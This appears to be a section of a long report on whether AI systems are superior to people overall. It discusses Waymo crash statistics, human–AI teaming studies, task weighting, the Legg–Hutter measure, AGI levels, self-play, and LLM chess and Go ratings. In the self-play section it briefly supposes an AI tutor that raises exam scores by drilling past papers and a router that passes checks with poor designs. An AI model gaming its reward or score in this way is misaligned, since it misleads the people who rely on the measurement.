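Results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in what counts as reportable may explain some of the difference. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven few miles there.

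Waymo chooses where its cars drive, so the results apply only to similar places and conditions. It had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, about 89% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where snow is very rare. The company did not offer motorway trips to the public until late 2025, so the published comparison is about city streets and does not show how the cars would perform on icy country roads.

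The record is also too short to compare deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so we would expect about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles of average driving and only about three in 271.3 million.

"Human drivers" in these studies means everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. That average is the relevant comparison if a driverless taxi replaces a typical driver, but a sober professional would be harder to beat. Newer cars can also brake automatically, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that accounted for this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids.

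Waymo also has remote staff who can advise its cars in confusing situations, so its safety record reflects the staff and the software together. The service is clearly safer than average human driving on the streets where it operates. Calling its driving superhuman would require a comparison with the safest drivers, which nobody has made.

### When people and programs work together

MASAI showed that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. It could not show whether they did better than the AI alone, because no group had its images read only by the AI. A person working with AI can easily do better than a person without it and still do worse than the AI alone.

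In a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

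Two of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | Program alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

When people were better at the task than the program, as with the birds, the pair usually beat either one working alone, but when the program was better, the pair usually did worse than the program alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the program's advice.

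Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a person reviews its answers. The person corrects half of the 10 mistakes but also overrules a tenth of the 90 correct answers, so the pair gets 90 + 5 − 9 = 86 right. With a program this accurate, the person must be nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one for the pair to match the program alone.

The results also depended on the type of task. Pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose between given options, such as when judging whether a review was fake. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better on average, but only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks, and the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the experiments also took place before people had much practice with LLMs.

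Julian Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in 2025 and were more optimistic. Most of the experiments didn't tell participants whether their answers were right, so people had little chance to learn when the program was reliable. Pairs did relatively better where participants received this feedback, especially when the program also explained its answers. Results were worse where the program gave explanations but participants got no feedback. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the idea that feedback caused the improvement is promising but still needs testing.

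Using AI can also change how well people perform without it. The Decoder describes a Polish study of doctors who had begun regularly using AI to find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In the examinations they did without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have changed at the same time. If the effect is real, a hospital that measures its doctors' unaided skill after introducing AI will overestimate how much the program adds.

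## What self-learning and generality add to claims of overall superiority

Programs are better than people at Go and weather forecasting but worse at housework and large circuit boards. Anyone who claims that machines are now superior overall has to combine such results somehow. The claim could mean that machines are better at many tasks, on a weighted average of all tasks, or at everything, and each meaning requires different evidence.

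### Many tasks, a weighted average, or everything

Suppose a machine scores 1.0 on games and 0.4 on circuit-board routing, while a person scores 0.25 and 0.9. The numbers are invented. If routing has weight w and games have weight 1 − w, the averages are

machine: 1.0 × (1 − w) + 0.4 × w = 1 − 0.6w
person: 0.25 × (1 − w) + 0.9 × w = 0.25 + 0.65w.

The machine and the person are equal when the weight on routing, w, is 0.6. The machine leads at lower weights, and the person leads at higher ones.

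Counting tasks weights them implicitly, because the result depends on how the list divides them. If a list has chess, Go, shogi and Stratego as four tasks and circuit-board routing as a fifth, the machine wins four out of five and leads by 0.88 to 0.38 on an equal-weighted average. If the list instead counts games as one task and splits routing into boards for phones, cars, computers and medical devices, the person wins four out of five and leads by 0.77 to 0.52.

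The scoring rule matters just as much. Suppose the routing test gave credit for each connection instead of only for finished boards, and the scores rose to 0.95 for the machine and 1.0 for the person. The person would then come out ahead only if routing counted for at least about 94% of the total, even though neither one's routing ability had changed.

People who define general intelligence often give some abilities more weight than others without saying so. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This gives little weight to board games, but also to some abilities that people value without paying for them.

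The claim that a machine is better at everything is the strongest, because such a machine leads on every average, whatever the weights. It is also the easiest to refute, because one task at which people lead is enough. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a similar standard, under which a system reaches a level only if its worst results in every family of tests pass a threshold. This removes the weights, but the result still depends on the choice of threshold. In the invented case, the machine passes at a threshold of 0.3 and the person, who is bad at games, fails, while both fail at 0.5.

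### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to settle the weights mathematically. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or task that a computer could in principle simulate. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The intelligence of an agent π is

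Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every such environment μ. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which cannot exceed 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but gives 58 next. An agent that prefers the simpler rule will do better on average under this measure.

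Deep Blue was extremely good at chess but scores very low, because it could do nothing else and chess, which takes many bits to describe, has a tiny weight. If chess needed 1,000 bits and a simple guessing game needed 20, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the total, while even a 1% improvement at the guessing game would add vastly more. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a crude program that remembers which action has earned the most after each observation and usually repeats it.

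The measure has practical and philosophical problems. No program can calculate K exactly for every environment, which makes it hard to build a usable test, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging an agent across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

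The weights also depend on which programming language describes the environments. Description lengths in any two reasonable languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. A language with the rules of chess built in could describe chess in one bit, and Deep Blue's score would rise sharply. Somebody therefore still has to choose the weights. The formula also gives almost no weight to complicated jobs such as laying out a circuit board, so a high score would be little evidence of who does such jobs better.

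### What the no-free-lunch theorem does not imply

People sometimes cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 to argue that no machine could be better at everything. The theorem concerns methods that search for the best option by trying one after another. If every possible assignment of values to the options is equally likely, all methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well on average.

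Suppose two boxes can each be empty or contain a prize, which gives four possible arrangements. Opening box A first finds a prize immediately in two of them, as does opening box B first, so neither method is better. But if the arrangement with a prize only in B never occurs, opening A first succeeds in two of the remaining three, while opening B first succeeds in only one.

Real tasks are like the second case. Nearly all the arrangements that the theorem averages over have no pattern, so nothing learned from one option helps with the next. Chess positions, proteins and circuit boards all have patterns, and a method that exploits them can outperform other methods on every task that anyone cares about. The theorem does not imply that a program has to get worse at one real task to get better at another. It also applies to people, so it can't show that human intelligence is general in a way that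 machine intelligence can't be.

The no-free-lunch theorem may not cover self-play. In 2005, Wolpert and Macready showed that when the goal is to train a champion by playing candidates against each other, some methods do better than others even when results are averaged over all possible games.

### The grid in "Levels of AGI"

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system at least as capable as people at most tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, the original version of their *Position* paper, do not combine performance and generality into one number. They place each system in a grid, here without its bottom level for software that is not AI:

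| Level | Compared with skilled adults | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Gemini in 2023 |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, image generators | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
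| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero, Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

The examples date from January 2024, and Morris and colleagues call them approximate. A program can reach higher levels in the narrow column without qualifying as general, so a win at Go does not count towards overall superiority on the grid. To be general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.

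Even the top level of general AI does not mean "better at everything", because physical tasks are optional, so a system at that level could still do laundry badly. The lower levels leave larger gaps. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the competent level as the 50th percentile across "most tasks", which again raises the problem of how to count tasks.

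The grid also needs tests that do not yet exist, and without them a system is much easier to place in the narrow column than in the general one. Burnell and colleagues, who proposed a follow-up in 2026, concluded that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI missed parts of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people.

### Why narrow wins may prove little

A few days after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* argued that the victory was possible because AlphaGo did nothing but play Go. Similarly, a hoe digs better than a hand axe but is worse at cutting wood. Of two otherwise equal devices, the one without irrelevant abilities should win, and people have too many abilities to be the best at any one task.

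A designer who can build anything also has more options than evolution had with the human body. The article gives the example of diving. People have swum to 331 feet unaided and 702 feet with fins, weights and inflatable bags. In machines, they have reached the deepest part of the ocean, almost seven miles down, but that depth isn't evidence that the machines have greater athletic ability.

If this argument is right, programs should eventually win at every task that people can specify precisely, and we should learn little from each win about how programs will do at other tasks. Enough of these wins could still leave people with no task at which they are best, even if no single program could do more than one.

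Specialized programs do badly when the task changes. *Universal Intelligence* points out that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it. Hans Berliner, whose backgammon program beat a world champion in 1979, was himself a world-class player of chess and bridge. Epstein (2022), in *Playing for More than the Win*, notes that a program like him would need to be able to learn games in general.

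In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, centred his definition of intelligence on how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer can achieve skill with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason.

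Go shows how much skill and learning efficiency can differ. A student who plays ten games a day for ten years plays about 36,500. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days, about 134 times as many. It became far more skilful than any student but learned much less from each game. It was still the faster learner when measured in days, so the comparison depends on whether games or time is scarce. The student also began with years of experience of the world, while AlphaGo Zero began with random weights.

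Chollet's distinction matters most when tasks keep changing. Someone who needs an accurate weather forecast has no reason to care how efficiently the program learned to make it. GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than a typical successful player, which makes recent general models harder to dismiss as collections of skills gained through extensive training. But Astra's efficiency in Chollet's sense is hard to judge, because its developers had already trained it on an enormous amount of other material.

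### One method, many tasks

The best reason to think that narrow wins are evidence of overall superiority is that similar methods have produced so many of them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made this case in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, which helped at first, but that these programs then lost to general methods that could use more computing power. He singled out two such methods, search and learning.

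The history of game programs mostly supports him. In 1959, Arthur Samuel considered two designs for a checkers program that could learn. One was a network that would start with random behaviour and learn from reward and punishment, and the other was a system built specifically for checkers. According to Epstein, Samuel sensibly chose the second because computers of the time were too slow for the first. Deep Blue's evaluation function later had 8,000 terms, which its team tuned with the help of grandmasters. AlphaZero then learned chess without human examples, using a modern version of the design Samuel rejected.

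Stockfish, which lost to AlphaZero in 2017, has since replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) note in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Arimaa is an exception so far, since nobody has claimed the prize for a self-taught program that can beat Sharp, which uses a hand-written evaluation.

In 2025, Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, extended the argument in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They expect AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions, because human writing can teach a system only what people already know. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by practising with software that checks whether a proof is valid.

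A method can succeed at many tasks without producing one machine that can do them all. DeepMind, for example, trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game. The record supports the claim that researchers could build superior machines for many more tasks if they tried, but it gives much less support to the claim that any existing machine is superior overall.

### What self-play needs

Self-play, and reinforcement learning in a simulator more generally, works best with an accurate simulator, cheap trials and an automatic score. Tasks differ greatly in how much of this they offer:

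| Task | Simulator | Speed of practice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Exact | About 19 games a second in AlphaGo Zero's first run | The rules decide who won |
| Drone racing | Good after correction with real flights | About 33,000 steps a second | Gates passed and time taken |
| Circuit-board routing | Ordinary design software | About 15 seconds per medium board for the learned router CADET | Automatic, but misses some electrical faults |
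| Folding laundry | Poor | Minutes per garment | A person usually has to judge |
| Breast screening | None for the main outcome | Two years to follow up each woman | Missed cancers, about one per 650 women |

This fits most of the results. Programs are far ahead in the first row, competitive with champions in the second, and about as good as an older autorouter on medium boards in the third. They are well behind people at laundry. AI support has done well in breast screening, but nobody trained the program by trial and error, which would have meant letting it miss cancers and waiting two years for the result.

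The last row also shows that self-play is only one way to succeed. Mammography programs learn from past images with known diagnoses, GenCast learned from decades of recorded weather, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had worked out. A task without a simulator may therefore still be open to automation if there is a large collection of examples with reliable answers. Housework currently has neither, which is probably why companies are paying people to steer robots through it.

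For tasks without an exact score, Silver and Sutton suggest rewarding agents with measurements from the real world, such as a user's resting heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor. This would supply a score, but the trials would still be slow, since an exam takes place months after the teaching. The measurement can also differ from the goal. A tutor could raise exam results by drilling past papers, just as a router can pass a design-rule check with a USB connection that no engineer would have drawn.

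Sutton is right that general methods keep winning on tasks where it is easy to practice and to measure success. But as the critics point out, such tasks are an unusual sample, because researchers pick them partly for those qualities. Someone who estimates overall superiority from the published victories therefore gives games a very large weight.

### Language models against game engines

LLMs come closer than any game engine to the general column of the grid, but until recently they played chess, which they weren't built for, very badly. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 44 models that each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask to see the board and a list of legal moves. Those trained to reason at length before answering won only 45% of their games on average, and the others won less than 1%.

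Models without this reasoning training lost 72% of their games by breaking the test's instructions, for example by repeatedly giving an invalid move, rather than through poor strategy. GPT-4.1-mini, one of these models, also blundered on 31% of its turns, compared with 4% for the reasoning model o4-mini at medium effort. A blunder was defined as a move that cuts the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

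OpenAI's o3 was the strongest of the models that Kolasani and colleagues then tested against a chess engine with adjustable strength. At its low-effort setting, o3 had an estimated rating of 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the average for the site's players.

Newer models are much better. Bhaskar and colleagues rated several systems in October 2026 and compared them with the ratings of grandmasters in fast games on another website, Lichess. The two figures for parts of their own model, Queen, come from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026):

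| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Queen's language model with its engine network removed | 514 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen's engine network alone | 2987 |

Ratings from the two websites are not directly comparable, but the improvement since o3 is far too large to be explained by their different rating scales. Gemini 3.1 Pro is now better than most people who play chess but still far below the specialists. Under the Elo formula, it would score about 4.5% against the median grandmaster and 1% against the engine network, which plays without search. Full engines, which do search, are even stronger.

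Test conditions can change these ratings greatly. *ChessBench* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro only 1149, more than 1,000 points lower. It attributes much of the weakness to illegal moves, which a test can forgive, forbid or count as a loss, but the chatbot Claude wrote the analysis, so its details need checking. According to Chessdom, the first chess ranking in Kaggle Game Arena, a public contest between LLMs, allowed only text, with no tools and no check on whether moves were legal. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro led the chess table in February 2026, but that table compares models only with one another, so it cannot show how they would do against people.

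Go has been harder for LLMs. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 positions and counted an answer as correct if it was among the moves KataGo suggested, usually the top ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tested, got 34% right, while a version of KataGo trained to imitate beginners got 67%. People have written much less about individual Go positions than about mathematics or programming, so LLMs have less to learn from. The general models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may have improved at Go as they have at chess.

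### Attaching or training a specialist

A general model can get around its weakness by using a specialist system, most simply by calling one as a tool. An LLM that sends every position to Stockfish and copies the reply plays as well as Stockfish, but so would a beginner who did the same. The result shows that the LLM can use a chess engine, which is useful, but it isn't evidence of how well the LLM plays chess on its own.

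Queen combines the two more closely. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to a small language model with almost no chess training. The connecting layers let the language model read the engine network's internal representation of the board. They trained these layers on millions of routine questions about positions, such as which pieces could give check. The questions started with the current board and moved on to boards several moves ahead.

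 Software wrote and checked all the answers.

Queen then learned to explain its moves, starting from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. In each later round, it analysed the positions that its most promising moves would lead to and combined those analyses into a better explanation of the current position. It then learned to produce the better explanation directly, much as AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of its own search. Over seven rounds, Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697.

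Most of Queen's playing strength came from the engine network. On its own, the network is 290 points stronger than Queen, while the language model without it lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown. Still, Queen had the network from the start, so its gain of more than 900 points came from learning to use the network better. The language model adds explanations that a person can read. Other language models judged the quality of those explanations, so how much students would learn about chess from them is still unknown.

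*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a similar link between a language model and KataGo. The task was to predict which move a human player of a given rank would choose. With access to KataGo's internal representation, the largest model correctly predicted 48% of moves by mid-level amateurs and 50% by strong ones. When it received KataGo's top moves as text instead, it predicted 36% and 39%. A general model apparently benefits more from a specialist system when it receives more than the system's final answer.

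A specialist system can also be used to train a general model that then works without it. Ma and colleagues used KataGo to analyse ten million Go positions, turned the analyses into text, and trained general models on this text mixed with mathematics and programming problems. They then applied reinforcement learning, with a reward of up to 1 for KataGo's top-ranked move, 0.8 for its second or third choice and 0.6 for the rest of its top ten. The smaller of the two resulting models, both called LoGos, scored 88% on the Go test.

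LoGos mostly kept its other abilities while learning Go. The smaller version scored 93.2% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 92.6% for an ordinary model of the same family and size, but it did slightly worse on a set of hard science questions. This is slight evidence that a system can become good at one task without giving up breadth. Ma and colleagues claim professional strength at Go, but they base this on games against programs that imitate professionals. The 88% figure is also a lenient measure, because KataGo's tenth choice may be a poor move and a single bad move can lose a game.

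General models can also help to write specialists. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) took algorithms discovered with the help of LLMs and tested them against KataGo on a 13 × 13 Go board. The best of them scored about 2% against KataGo's weakest setting, which uses almost no search. Oddly, it did better against stronger settings, reaching 15% with a margin of 9 points, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. The algorithms play far worse than KataGo, but an LLM that could reliably build a strong specialist for each new task would weaken the distinction between narrow and general systems.

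### Whether a set of specialists is one system

Suppose a company puts a chess engine, a Go program, a weather model and a circuit-board router behind one chat window, with an LLM that passes each request to the right program. A user who sees only the answers has no reason to care how many programs produced them. Morris and colleagues want to judge systems by what they can do, not how they do it. On that principle, the collection counts as one system that is superhuman at several tasks.

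The objection concerns tasks that are not on the list. The collection can do only what its parts and the LLM can already do. If somebody changes the rules of chess, the engine is useless and the LLM has to play without it, at a much lower level. A good test would therefore include new tasks and variations of old ones. If the LLM could train a new specialist without human help, and the test allowed time for this, the objection would be much weaker.

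The collection's performance also depends on whether the LLM chooses the right specialist. If each specialist scores 0.9 on its own task, the LLM chooses correctly 80% of the time, and a wrong choice scores zero, the system averages 0.72, so judging it by the specialists' separate records would overstate what the user gets.

A fair comparison would match a collection of programs against a team of human specialists, such as a Go champion, a meteorologist and a circuit-board engineer. Comparing the whole collection with one person would put people at the same disadvantage a single model faces when it is compared with the pooled answers of a panel.

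People can also use the same programs. In the invented example at the start, a person with a game engine on a laptop would score 1.0 on games and still 0.9 on routing, so they would lead the machine no matter how small the weight on routing was.
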